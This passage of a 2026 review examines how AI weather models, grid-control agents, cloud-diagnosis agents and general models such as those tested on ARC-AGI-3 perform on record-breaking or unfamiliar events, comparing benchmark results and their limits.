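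| Type of record | Truth taken from | HRES | Three AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ERA5 | 2.27 °C | 1.42–1.48 °C |
| Heat | ECMWF analysis | 0.87 °C | 1.40–1.49 °C |
| Cold | ERA5 | 2.51 °C | 1.91–2.26 °C |
| Cold | ECMWF analysis | 1.25 °C | 1.69–1.70 °C |
| Wind | ERA5 | 1.35 m/s | 1.50–1.60 m/s |
| Wind | ECMWF analysis | 1.16 m/s | 1.43–1.53 m/s |

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured the AI models' errors against ERA5 and HRES's errors against the ECMWF analysis, which is common practice. For heat, that would give errors of 0.87 °C for HRES and 1.42–1.48 °C for the AI models. HRES has larger heat errors than the AI models when all are measured against ERA5, but smaller ones when all are measured against the ECMWF analysis, as Zhang and colleagues did in a separate check. Neither standard is neutral, because the AI models learned from ERA5 and the ECMWF analysis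 comes from HRES's own forecasting system. The result for wind is more robust, because HRES had smaller errors on wind records by either standard.

### Why a perfect average looks too low

There is also a dispute about what a single number means as a forecast. Suppose the best possible forecast of tomorrow's temperature in a town is a bell curve centred on 39 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. Given as a single number, the mean of 39 °C is a forecast of no record, even though the probability of breaking the record is 16%.

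If the same situation arises 100 times, about 16 of the days will break the record, with an average temperature of about 40.5 °C. Judged on those days alone, the forecast looks 1.5 °C too low, although its average error over all 100 days is zero. The apparent error grows with the margin by which the record is broken. About 2% of the days exceed 41 °C, and they average about 41.4 °C, so the same perfect forecast looks 2.4 °C too low on those days.

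Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that if the information behind a forecast stays the same, selecting more extreme outcomes can increase the apparent shortfall of a perfect mean forecast but cannot reduce it. A shortfall that grows with the record margin therefore does not by itself show that a model cannot extrapolate.

Testing only on days that turned out extreme favours forecasts that predict extremes too often, a problem statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*. It applies to the AI models in Zhang and colleagues' study because developers train such models to minimise squared error, which pushes their forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes. HRES, a physics-based model, instead calculates one physically possible course of the weather, which may overshoot a record or miss it.

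To address this problem, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases where HRES and GraphCast had both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was again more accurate. When Van Velthoven and colleagues made a similar check for heat, however, the AI models were more accurate when scored against ERA5, while HRES was more accurate when scored against the ECMWF analysis.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, tried to separate the information in a forecast from its format. They used the weather that had followed each model's forecasts to convert its single-number forecasts into probabilities. For example, if a model's forecasts of 39 °C often preceded days of 41 °C, the converted forecast gives 41 °C a substantial probability. After this conversion, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records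 for every variable and lead time they considered, including rainfall.

Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same year they tested, so the result measures how much information the forecasts contained, including some that a user could not have extracted at the time. When they fitted it to earlier years for two of the models, the ranking mostly held for moderate extremes, but performance generally fell further short of its potential as the thresholds became more extreme. In parallel work on 2022, they started all models from the same ECMWF analysis and evaluated them against it. After conversion, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently better overall. Much of the AI models' deficit on records therefore looks correctable, but rarer events provide fewer past cases for learning the correction.

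### Forecasts that give probabilities

Newer AI models avoid the problem by producing an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that each describe one way the weather could develop. If 8 of an ensemble's 50 forecasts predict temperatures above 40 °C, the ensemble gives a 16% chance of exceeding 40 °C. Weather centres have issued ensembles from physics-based models for decades, so researchers can compare AI ensembles directly with those.

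*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) compared AI and physics-based forecasts of record heat over the world's land in 2022, up to five days ahead. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, an AI ensemble from Google DeepMind. When London broke its heat record on 19 July 2022, the observed temperature was above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles still gave some probability to temperatures near it.

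Part of that gap has little to do with AI, because ECMWF's raw ensemble is known to forecast too narrow a range of temperatures near the ground, and weather services routinely correct such forecasts before using them. A simple statistical correction reduced the share of missed records to 9–16%, about the same as WeatherNext 2, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the raw ensemble, and the corrected ensemble scored 14% better, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

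The results also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat and the ECMWF analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues used the ECMWF analysis for their main results, and the ranking became inconsistent when they used ERA5 instead. They also compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles again did better than the raw physics-based ensemble, but by a smaller margin: 50–52% of station records were above every AI member's forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

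Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022 to see how they performed as events went further beyond the previous record. They measured how far an event exceeded the record in units of the usual year-to-year variation in local extremes. For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than ECMWF's ensemble at the old record, and 55–62% better at two units beyond it. A cap on AI forecasts would have made this advantage shrink beyond the record.

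The heat result is less impressive than it seems because the score covers all days, including those without a record. At the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from giving less probability to records that did not happen. At two units beyond the old record, the physics-based ensemble gave record heat eight times too much probability, judged against ERA5, which left a lot of room for improvement. Heat went that far in only 28 cases, and on those WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble on a measure of the whole forecast. Fewer false alarms help a dam operator who would otherwise waste water, but they are weak evidence that the model forecasts the worst days well.

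The evidence is better for cold. All four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one on the 203 cases at two units beyond the record. For wind, AI's advantage shrank the further winds exceeded the record and the further ahead the forecast was. Three of the four AI ensembles were 16–19% better than the physics-based one at the old record two days ahead. At two units beyond the record and ten days ahead, two of those three were about 5% worse, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better. The fourth, a lightweight version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, was worse on wind throughout.

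A November review, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), still found physics-based models better at forecasting records. It covered 73 journal articles, of which only a handful dealt with record-breaking events. Almost all of the tests on records used models that predict a mean, so the conclusion applies better to mean forecasts than to the ensembles now in use. The review also left out preprints, including the October comparisons, and Messori, Lau and colleagues expected AI models to improve further soon.

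### New to one place or new to the planet

Sun and colleagues' cyclone experiment seems to contradict the October results, since AI failed beyond its training data in the first and often did well in the second. The difference between predicting means and predicting probabilities cannot explain the contrast. All versions of FourCastNet had the same training objective and were tested on the same 20 storms, so any penalty for predicting a mean affected all of them. Only the versions trained on strong cyclones predicted most of the strengthening, so the others must have failed because their training data lacked such storms.

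A better explanation is that "unprecedented" meant different things in the two kinds of test. A local record is new to one place in one month. London had never recorded 40 °C in July before 2022, but Seville had, and a global model is trained on data from both cities. The cyclone experiment removed strong tropical cyclones anywhere in the world from the training data, so the model had no similar storms to learn from.

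The most direct support comes from the same experiment, in which the models did much better when strong cyclones from only one ocean were missing from the training data. A second case is the Dubai flood of April 2024. Up to 259.5 mm of rain fell in the United Arab Emirates that day, reportedly a national record, and Dubai Airport received about a year and a half's worth of rain (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). According to Messori and colleagues' summary of *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model forecast the rain up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. Sun and colleagues attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in that data, and call the effect *translocation*.

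For heat, the explanation is plausible but untested. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a local record may resemble weather a model has seen elsewhere, but they did not measure how often it does. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and suggest experiments that remove extreme events from the training data. Until someone retrains a modern AI ensemble without heatwaves, nobody can tell how much of its skill on record heat depends on having seen similar heat elsewhere.

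Translocation does not settle the dispute between Zhang et al. and Wessel et al. either, because both used local records. Their disagreement has more to do with means, probabilities and which data are treated as the truth.

If translocation is the main mechanism, infrastructure operators have a reason to pool data. A demand model trained on data from colder grids, such as Canada's, as well as from Texas might forecast a record Texas freeze better than one trained on Texas data alone, provided that buildings and heaters in both places respond to cold in a similar way. But none of these weather tests involves a cause that nobody had considered, such as the fault in the inverter software.

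### AI forecasts in use

Through September 6, 2026, Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific better than any other publicly available model, as Michael Lowry reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the official US National Hurricane Center forecasts. Its track forecasts had also beaten the official ones at most lead times in 2025. Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones, and an older method that blends several models and corrects their biases predicted intensity best.

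Sun and colleagues point out that a storm's track depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. Good track forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a model can extrapolate. Intensity is a harder test. By June, ECMWF's AI model had been predicting intensity less accurately than a simple average of past storms would. In August, its developers added a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms, but the correction did not yet cover the model's ensemble.

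An AI model had a notable success in forecasting intensity in October 2025, when Hurricane Melissa became the strongest hurricane on record to make landfall in Jamaica. Google DeepMind reports in *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa's historic landfall* (2026) that its model helped the center predict both the storm's rapid intensification and its landfall, and that the early warnings gave people more time to prepare and evacuate. Melissa was unprecedented for Jamaica, but comparably strong storms had struck elsewhere, such as Typhoon Haiyan in the Philippines in 2013, so translocation could explain this forecast too.

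A steadier forecast can be more useful for an evacuation than a more accurate one. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped back and forth. The Hurricane Center's forecasters shifted their track gradually eastward, and a former branch chief there judged that they had settled on the right track sooner. The center accepts some loss of accuracy for steadier forecasts because officials find it hard to plan around a forecast that changes direction every six hours.

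Which model is better also depends on the costs of missed extremes and false alarms. Messori and colleagues describe an analysis of heat, cold and wind forecasts in which HRES caught more of the extremes and ECMWF's AI model raised fewer false alarms. HRES was therefore more valuable where protection was cheap compared with the damage, and the AI model was more valuable where protection was expensive. By that logic, a utility that only has to put a repair crew on standby should prefer the forecast that catches more extremes, while a city that would have to evacuate has more reason to avoid false alarms.

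Operators can combine AI and physics-based models. The review found some of the largest and most consistent gains in hybrids, in which AI corrects a physics-based forecast or supplies part of its input. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, a detailed physics-based model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain about 3 days ahead when it took the weather around its region from another physics-based model. With Pangu-Weather's forecast instead, the lead time increased to 8.5 days, which would give a dam operator more than five extra days to make room in a reservoir.

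## AI agents tested on simulated grid emergencies and cloud failures

When infrastructure fails, operators have to choose an action and find out what went wrong. Researchers have tested AI agents on both tasks. They mostly test the choice of action on simulated power grids and diagnosis on cloud services, the networked software that companies run in large data centres.

### Planning for lost components

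When a power line fails, its load shifts at once to other lines. If one of those stays overloaded too long, it disconnects automatically, its load shifts in turn, and the failure can cascade into a blackout. Operators therefore try to run a grid so that it could lose any single line, transformer or generator without breaking a safety limit. Engineers call this the N-1 rule, for a network of N components minus one. An N-2 study considers the loss of two components at once.

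Engineers check these cases with a *power-flow simulation*. They enter the demand, the output of each generator and the lines in service, and the program calculates the power on every line and the voltage at every *bus*, a point where lines, generators or customers connect. They then compare the results with the limits and call each breach a violation. Typically, each voltage must be between 0.95 and 1.05 times its design value, and no line may carry more than its rated capacity.

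Language models are poor at calculating power flows on their own. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) gave three models the data for standard test networks and asked for the power flows. They varied demand and generation at random so that memorised answers would not help. On a 118-bus network, GPT-5.5 was wrong by an average of 99 megawatts per line, and Claude Opus 4.7 by 68. When the models could call a simulator, the average error fell below 0.003 megawatts. Grid agents therefore usually use a language model to choose what to try and a simulator to do the arithmetic.

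### One repair, step by step

GridDebugAgent, which Rojas and colleagues built on the 2024 model GPT-4o, works this way. In one example, a user asks it to disconnect the line between buses 2 and 3 and report any violations.

1. The agent saves a copy of the network, takes the line out of service and runs the simulation.
2. The simulation gives voltages of 1.07 at bus 5 and 1.09 at bus 7, both above the limit of 1.05.
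3. The agent lowers the voltage settings of two generators to 1.05 and runs the simulation again.
4. The simulation shows no violations, and the agent reports that it has repaired the network.

The agent also reports that the outage caused the high voltages, which is doubtful. Another example in the same paper shows an intact 14-bus network with exactly the same voltages at buses 5 and 7. If both examples used that network, the voltages were already too high before the line went out. The agent would then have fixed the problem but misidentified its cause, an error that would matter to an investigator, though perhaps not to an operator in a hurry.

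Rojas and colleagues tested the agent on 13 preset scenarios on each of three networks, 39 in all. The scenarios included line outages, equipment failures and imbalances between demand and generation. For comparison, GPT-4o was also asked to propose a single repair, using the same kinds of action but without running a simulation first.

| Network | Single step: full repairs | Single step: violations | GridDebugAgent: full repairs | GridDebugAgent: violations |
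|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 0 of 13 | 48 → 36 | 8 of 13 | 48 → 8 |
| 30 buses | 3 of 13 | 128 → 122 | 6 of 13 | 128 → 67 |
| 57 buses | 0 of 13 | 321 → 317 | 3 of 13 | 321 → 162 |

GridDebugAgent fully repaired 17 of the 39 scenarios, compared with 3 for the single step, and roughly halved the total number of violations. Checking and revising helped a lot, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the simulator from that of the extra attempts. The agent did worse on larger networks, partly because it ran out of its 50 permitted rounds, and a real transmission grid can have thousands of buses.

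The score counts only violations. The agents were allowed to cut off customers, so a repair that blacked out a town would score the same as one that kept everyone supplied. The evaluation also did not compare the agents with human operators or with the optimisation programs that engineers already use. The scenarios were new instances of familiar kinds of failure.

### Finding the most dangerous pair of failures

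Operators can't examine every combination of failures on a large grid. A network with 10,000 lines has about 50 million pairs, so they have to choose which to simulate. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents choose well. Its 39-bus network had 46 candidate branches (lines and transformers), which makes 1,035 possible pairs. An agent could simulate 80 of them and then had to submit the 20 it considered most severe. A program hidden from the agent simulated all 1,035 to find the true top 20.

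GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20 worst pairs of branches on average. A simple rule that picks pairs already carrying heavy loads found 52%, and random choice found 8%. The agents could call a tool that ranked pairs by this rule, so GPT-5.5 would have matched the rule by simulating the top 80 pairs. GPT-5.5's results also varied widely across the eight versions of the task, which differed only in demand and generation.

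The three other language models did worse. Qwen3.5 did no better than random choice. Mistral-Nemo used only about a third of its permitted simulations on average. Command-R found some severe pairs but usually failed to submit a final answer. None of the four models used the available tool for changing generator output to make the grid safer. A scripted program that used it reduced the average severity of the worst 20 cases by 8%.

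In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) gave language models an easier task, finding the five most critical single-line outages on a 118-bus network. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, produced the same list and a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini replaced one line and reported a worst overload of 165%. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer to check the lists against. All six models used the same simulator, so taking every number from a reliable simulator does not guarantee consistent conclusions. The models took 25 to 93 seconds, which may be fast enough for a slowly overloading line but not for the fastest disturbances.

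Both tests involved a type of danger known in advance, the loss of lines or other branches. Mylonas and colleagues' results show that an agent can search badly even within an existing list of failures.

### Competitions in running a grid

Earlier research on AI grid control mostly used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. The French grid operator RTE and its partners ran a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes an early competition, which used a 14-bus network.

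The 2020 competition was much larger, with over 300 participants. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes how each agent had to keep a simulated grid supplied for a week, acting every five minutes. It could switch connections in more than 70,000 ways or, at a higher cost, change the output of power plants. It could also simulate the immediate effect of an action before taking it, and all ten top-ranked teams used this option. A score of 0 meant doing no better than an agent that never acted, and 80 meant getting through every week without a blackout. Agents could earn up to 20 more points by reducing costs.

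In one track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The winning agent, from the Chinese company Baidu, scored 59, compared with about 25 for a rule-based expert system. In the other track, the energy mix changed, and Baidu's agent won with 51. Agents had trained on mixes with 10% to 30% renewable energy, and the test used unfamiliar mixes within that range, so it measured how well they handled conditions between those they had trained on rather than beyond them.

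*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) comes closer to testing unseen attacks. It entered a strong agent from an earlier competition, which had no opponent, in the 2020 competition, where an opponent disconnected lines. The agent's score dropped dramatically. Agents that had trained against an opponent lost only a little when facing one, and they also beat the earlier agent when there were no attacks. This is consistent with the cyclone experiment, where models did much better if their training had included strong storms. But the comparison used only one agent from the earlier competition, so it is weak evidence about agents in general.

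Training against attacks doesn't produce one agent that is best on every test. *PowRL* (2022) reports that its agent was the only one tested to survive a scenario with one of the strongest attacks. But on one test set, an agent that had placed third in the 2020 competition survived 12 scenarios, while PowRL's agent survived 11 and Baidu's survived 10.

Competitors trained their agents on the same network used in the test, so the scores do not show how an agent would cope with a different layout. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) reports that developers often partly tailored their methods to the competition. The leaderboard ranks only programs, so it cannot show how human operators would have done in the same weeks, although Marot and colleagues describe one demonstration as superhuman.

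### What simulators cannot represent

None of these grid tests could have included the hypothetical failure in which inverters disturb one another. A power-flow simulation calculates the state a grid settles into after a change, but the inverters would fail before the grid settled. Mylonas and colleagues' simulator also has no voltage limits, so an agent using it could not have recognized the voltage dip as a problem.

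A dynamic simulator, which follows a grid from moment to moment, could in principle reproduce such a failure. Mylonas and colleagues mention a companion benchmark for dynamic studies. But the simulator would still miss the failure if nobody had modelled how the inverters affect one another, and the agent's simulations would then wrongly show that the grid was safe.

The GridDebugAgent test used the same simulator to check the agent's ideas during the repair and to score the result afterwards, so the simulator's model of the grid was correct by definition. When an emergency has a cause nobody considered, the model is wrong in some respect, and a mismatch between calculated and measured values may be the best clue responders have. An agent that relies too heavily on its simulator could ignore that clue, and none of these tests would penalise it.

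In one mildly encouraging example, the GridMind agent questioned a result that its simulator had reported as a successful solution. The simulator's figures showed 4,242 megawatts of demand but only 3,868 of generation. The agent pointed out that the two must balance in a feasible solution, suggested several possible reporting errors and recommended checks. This inconsistency was within the output of a single program, so it was easier to spot than a subtle conflict between a simulation and a live grid.

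### Diagnosing faults in the cloud

In most of the grid tests, the agent could look up which line was out, but cloud engineers often begin with only a complaint, such as failed payments. A cloud application can consist of dozens of small programs, called *services*, that depend on one another, so a fault in a database may appear as an error on the payment page. Engineers have to trace the error back to its source through logs, performance measurements and settings. Of the tasks researchers have tested AI on, this is the closest to forensic investigation, although engineers usually do it while customers are waiting.

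*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 754 such cases covering 57 types of fault. The cases use two demonstration applications, a shop with 11 services called OnlineBoutique and a booking system with 41 called TrainTicket. The researchers introduced each fault into a running system, confirmed that it caused the expected failure, and recorded how the system responded to 12 diagnostic tools. Every agent could then investigate the same incident in its own way, in up to 20 steps.

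An answer counted as correct only if it named both the faulty component and the type of fault. Eleven models averaged 0.59 accuracy on OnlineBoutique and 0.49 on TrainTicket. The best scores were 0.78 for GLM-5.1 on OnlineBoutique and 0.68 for GPT-5 on TrainTicket. The other models included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Stronger models than these were available by the end of 2026.

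Those averages include much lower accuracy on hard cases. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 was right in 88% of the easy cases and 89% of the medium ones, but in none of the hard ones. Qwen3.5-Plus did best on the hard cases, but was right in only 29% of them. These were performance problems, such as delayed or lost network traffic, in which every service could appear healthy while the whole application slowed down. The invented inverter failure would be hard to spot for the same reason.

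Even the hard cases were easier than a new failure, because Wang and colleagues gave the agents a list of permitted components and fault types. An agent could therefore choose a label by elimination. The recorded incidents came from real systems, so they could in principle contain effects that nobody had considered, but an agent would have had no label for a cause outside the list.

Agents were often better at locating a fault than at identifying its mechanism. On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of cases and the right type of fault in 69%. Responders may need only the location, but an investigator trying to prevent the next failure needs both.

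### Right answers without the evidence

Wang and colleagues also listed the facts an agent would need to prove each diagnosis, allowing for alternative routes to the same conclusion. GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without complete evidence in 33% of OnlineBoutique cases and 29% of TrainTicket cases. It had complete evidence but gave the wrong diagnosis in only 4% and 1.5% of cases, respectively.

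In one case, an unnamed model had to explain why a product catalogue had become slow. Alerts showed that response times had risen from about 2 milliseconds to 4,004. The model correctly attributed the slowdown to an artificial delay in the program's code, but it never opened the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds.

To check whether their standard was too strict, Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 100 correct but incompletely supported diagnoses from GPT-5 and two other models. In 73%, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. In another 22%, it had guessed while other causes were still possible. In only 5%, the agent had proved the cause in a valid way that the list of required facts did not cover.

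Guessing the cause from a telling symptom is often efficient when the cause is familiar. In an unprecedented failure, the same symptom can have a different cause, and an agent that guesses this way might confidently name a familiar fault. The missing evidence may therefore matter more in a novel emergency than it did in these tests, where the guess was usually good enough to earn credit.

How completely a model gathers evidence depends partly on the software around it. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in several agent programs, with up to 50 diagnostic steps. The model gathered all the evidence in 81% of TrainTicket cases in Codex, a general-purpose coding agent, compared with 38% in the basic agent. Its accuracy was also higher in Codex, at 0.67 compared with 0.55, but it used about 60% more text per case.

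*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) found a similar gap in a different collection of cases. In 5,000 investigations, agents often located the fault but failed to reconstruct how it had spread, especially the links between affected services. A prototype designed to address the agents' recurring errors improved accuracy in all fourteen set-ups tested, by between 3.5 and 35 percentage points, so some of the weakness can be corrected without a better model.

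### What newer models can do

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on models from late 2026. It compares two approaches on 90 cases selected from eight public collections of cloud failures. In one, the model could investigate freely, for example by writing its own database queries or analysis code. In the other, developers fixed part of the investigation in advance, such as the order of steps or which kinds of data to read.

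Agents were more accurate when they could investigate freely than when they followed partly fixed procedures. With free investigation, three mid-tier models (GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5) ranked the faulty component first in 65–77% of cases on average, depending on the software they used. The same models scored 16–53% with partly fixed procedures. Statistical methods without a language model scored 6–39%, and random guessing would have scored about 5%. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did best, scoring 74–87% when they could investigate freely.

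In one case, requests from a shop's cart service to its inventory service were failing. The cart's logs recorded 609 refused connections during the incident, up from 43 before it, and successful stock checks fell from 3,205 to zero. GPT-6 Luna identified the inventory service from a single package of data. An agent with fixed procedures can miss evidence like this, because it doesn't read the logs unless the procedure it has selected includes that step.

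These results suggest that a current model's own choice of where to look is often better than the procedure developers wrote for it. This matters for unprecedented failures, because an agent that could only follow written procedures would miss whatever they left out. More reasoning effort added at most a few percentage points and could take up to seven times as long.

The results are still little evidence of how agents would handle faults whose causes nobody had considered. The faults came from fault-injection tools, competition organisers and planned drills, and Bi and colleagues supplied a list of candidate components. The agents had to locate each fault but not explain its mechanism. An agent might correctly identify a component that was failing in a new way it could not explain, but the test was not designed to measure this. The scores also can't be compared directly with those from Cloud-OpsBench,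 which used different cases and usually required agents to identify both the component and the type of fault.

The evidence on grid emergencies is less recent. The grid tests described above used no model newer than GPT-5.5, so they probably understate what the best agents could do by December 2026.

### Real incidents and a misleading score

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses 950 reports of real incidents at Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, rather than faults introduced by researchers who already know the cause. Tran, Ha and colleagues removed sentences that revealed the cause and asked language models to infer it from a short summary. The models had no logs, measurements or diagnostic tools.

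Tran and colleagues checked 375 of the proposed causes by hand, 125 each from GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. Only 26% were correct, and the models' totals differed by at most two. Most of the correct answers left out important details, and only seven matched the true cause precisely.

In one incident in July 2022, Google customers could not attach files to support requests for five and a half hours. The cause was a changed setting in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among computers. The model's diagnosis was a failure in the upload function, probably in "the backend service, API, or database". This mostly restated the symptom and added vague possibilities. The answer still scored well on automatic measures of text similarity because it shared many words with the official explanation. Such scores can make a diagnosis look much better than it is, so only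 the checks by hand are good evidence of whether these models found the cause.

The three models named a cause in all but 16 (4%) of the 375 cases, even when they lacked the evidence to do so. In a control room, a plausible but unfounded diagnosis could send a repair crew to the wrong place. But the test doesn't show that AI cannot diagnose real incidents. A summary of the symptoms could not have shown that somebody had changed a load balancer, whereas an engineer could have looked through the recent changes. The models are also old by late-2026 standards.

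Past incident reports helped only modestly. When Tran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the five most similar earlier reports, its proposed causes moved slightly closer to the official ones in meaning, but not consistently in wording. Its proposed remedies improved more. The researchers did not check by hand whether these answers were more often correct.

Some of the 950 incidents may well have had causes that were new to the engineers involved, but the dataset does not mark which ones. The results therefore cannot show whether the models did worse on new kinds of failure than on recurring ones. Some of the reports may also have been in the models' training data, in which case the models would already have been exposed to even the new causes.

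### No test has withheld a type of fault

In the cyclone experiment, Sun and colleagues removed a whole class of storm from the training data. None of the cloud tests withheld a whole type of fault in this way. When Wang and colleagues studied whether agents benefit from past investigations, they split the cases of each fault type about evenly between the training and test sets, so the agents were tested on new cases of known types. With examples of successful investigations, average accuracy across three models rose from 0.70 to 0.79 on OnlineBoutique but fell from 0.58 to 0.56 on TrainTicket. Since the examples helped unevenly even with known types of fault, it would be optimistic to assume that they would help much with new ones. Wang and colleagues leave that question to future research.

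Withholding a fault type from a language model would be difficult. Wang and colleagues took their 57 types from official documentation, developers' discussions and academic papers, much of which was probably in the models' training data. They discarded 46 of 800 planned faults because these did not produce stable or diagnosable symptoms. Bi and colleagues excluded cases with several faults at once or no visible evidence of the fault. These exclusions make answers easier to grade but remove some of the conditions that make novel emergencies difficult.

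A simple improvement would be to leave the correct fault type off the list in some cases and allow the answer "none of these". Researchers could then measure how often an agent recognises that no listed fault type fits, and whether it still finds the faulty component. A harder version could use newly built software with a fault caused by an undocumented interaction, so that no model could have read about it. General tests such as ARC-AGI-3 include unfamiliar problems, but not failing infrastructure.

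Comparing AI agents with engineers would require giving both the same cases, tools and time limits. In Cloud-OpsBench, experienced practitioners reviewed the required evidence with the answers in front of them, but nobody measured how often they could have found the cause themselves. GPT-5 scored zero on the hard TrainTicket cases, but without that comparison, we can't tell whether an expert would have succeeded or whether most experts would also have failed with the same evidence. Simulator studies of human operators can't settle this because they used other scenarios.

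## General AI models tested on unfamiliar problems

Outside infrastructure, researchers can give an AI model a problem that is new to everyone, such as an invented game or an unsolved mathematical question. In 2026, general-purpose language models succeeded at both. Such problems directly test the ability to work out something unfamiliar, if necessary by combining distant fields, which is commonly thought to belong only to human experts.

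### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of 135 small computer games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or what counts as winning. The player has to try actions, watch what changes, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

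The designers tried to make games that could not be solved from memory. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and require only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that things fall. To check that two games differed, they tested whether one program at least 50% shorter than two separate programs could solve both. They also kept 110 games private and gave them rules mostly different from those of the public games.

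Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody can solve each one, not that everybody can. The score for a level compares the number of actions the AI took with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

An AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%, and a level it never finishes scores zero.

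In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of the models tested. GPT-5.5, the newest model in the previous section's grid tests, scored 0.43% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

A model could not score this high by trying every action, because the formula penalises wasted actions. An earlier version of the model, GPT-6 Astra, took fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to finish the games.

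Practice on similar games might explain part of the rise. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of puzzles like those in a test and then train it on the solutions. The Foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. Gemini 3, for example, used those tests' colour code correctly although the prompt never mentioned it. The private games make such practice less useful, but the scores alone can't rule it out. Similar practice for infrastructure failures would be harder to provide, because developers can generate new games much more easily than realistic disasters with causes nobody has considered.

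### What a model remembers between moves

The difference between 70.3% and 100% comes from the *harness*, the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what information it retains. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using them.

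ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The model's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness, but never fell below 96.7% on the adapted one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had solved more than the first level on the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six when it could keep its reasoning. Low scores can come from lost memory as well as from failure to discover the rules. But memory cannot explain the whole rise since March, because scores on the standard harness also rose greatly.

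The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies on equal terms. But a utility would have no reason to erase an agent's memory after each step, so the adapted score is more informative for infrastructure. The adaptation uses general features for managing long conversations, not advice about the games. Game-specific engineering is less reliable. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that software developed around three of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on a different one.

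### A proof that joined two fields

The games require no specialist knowledge, so they cannot show whether a model can combine knowledge from distant fields. A mathematical result from May 2026 is better evidence. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart.

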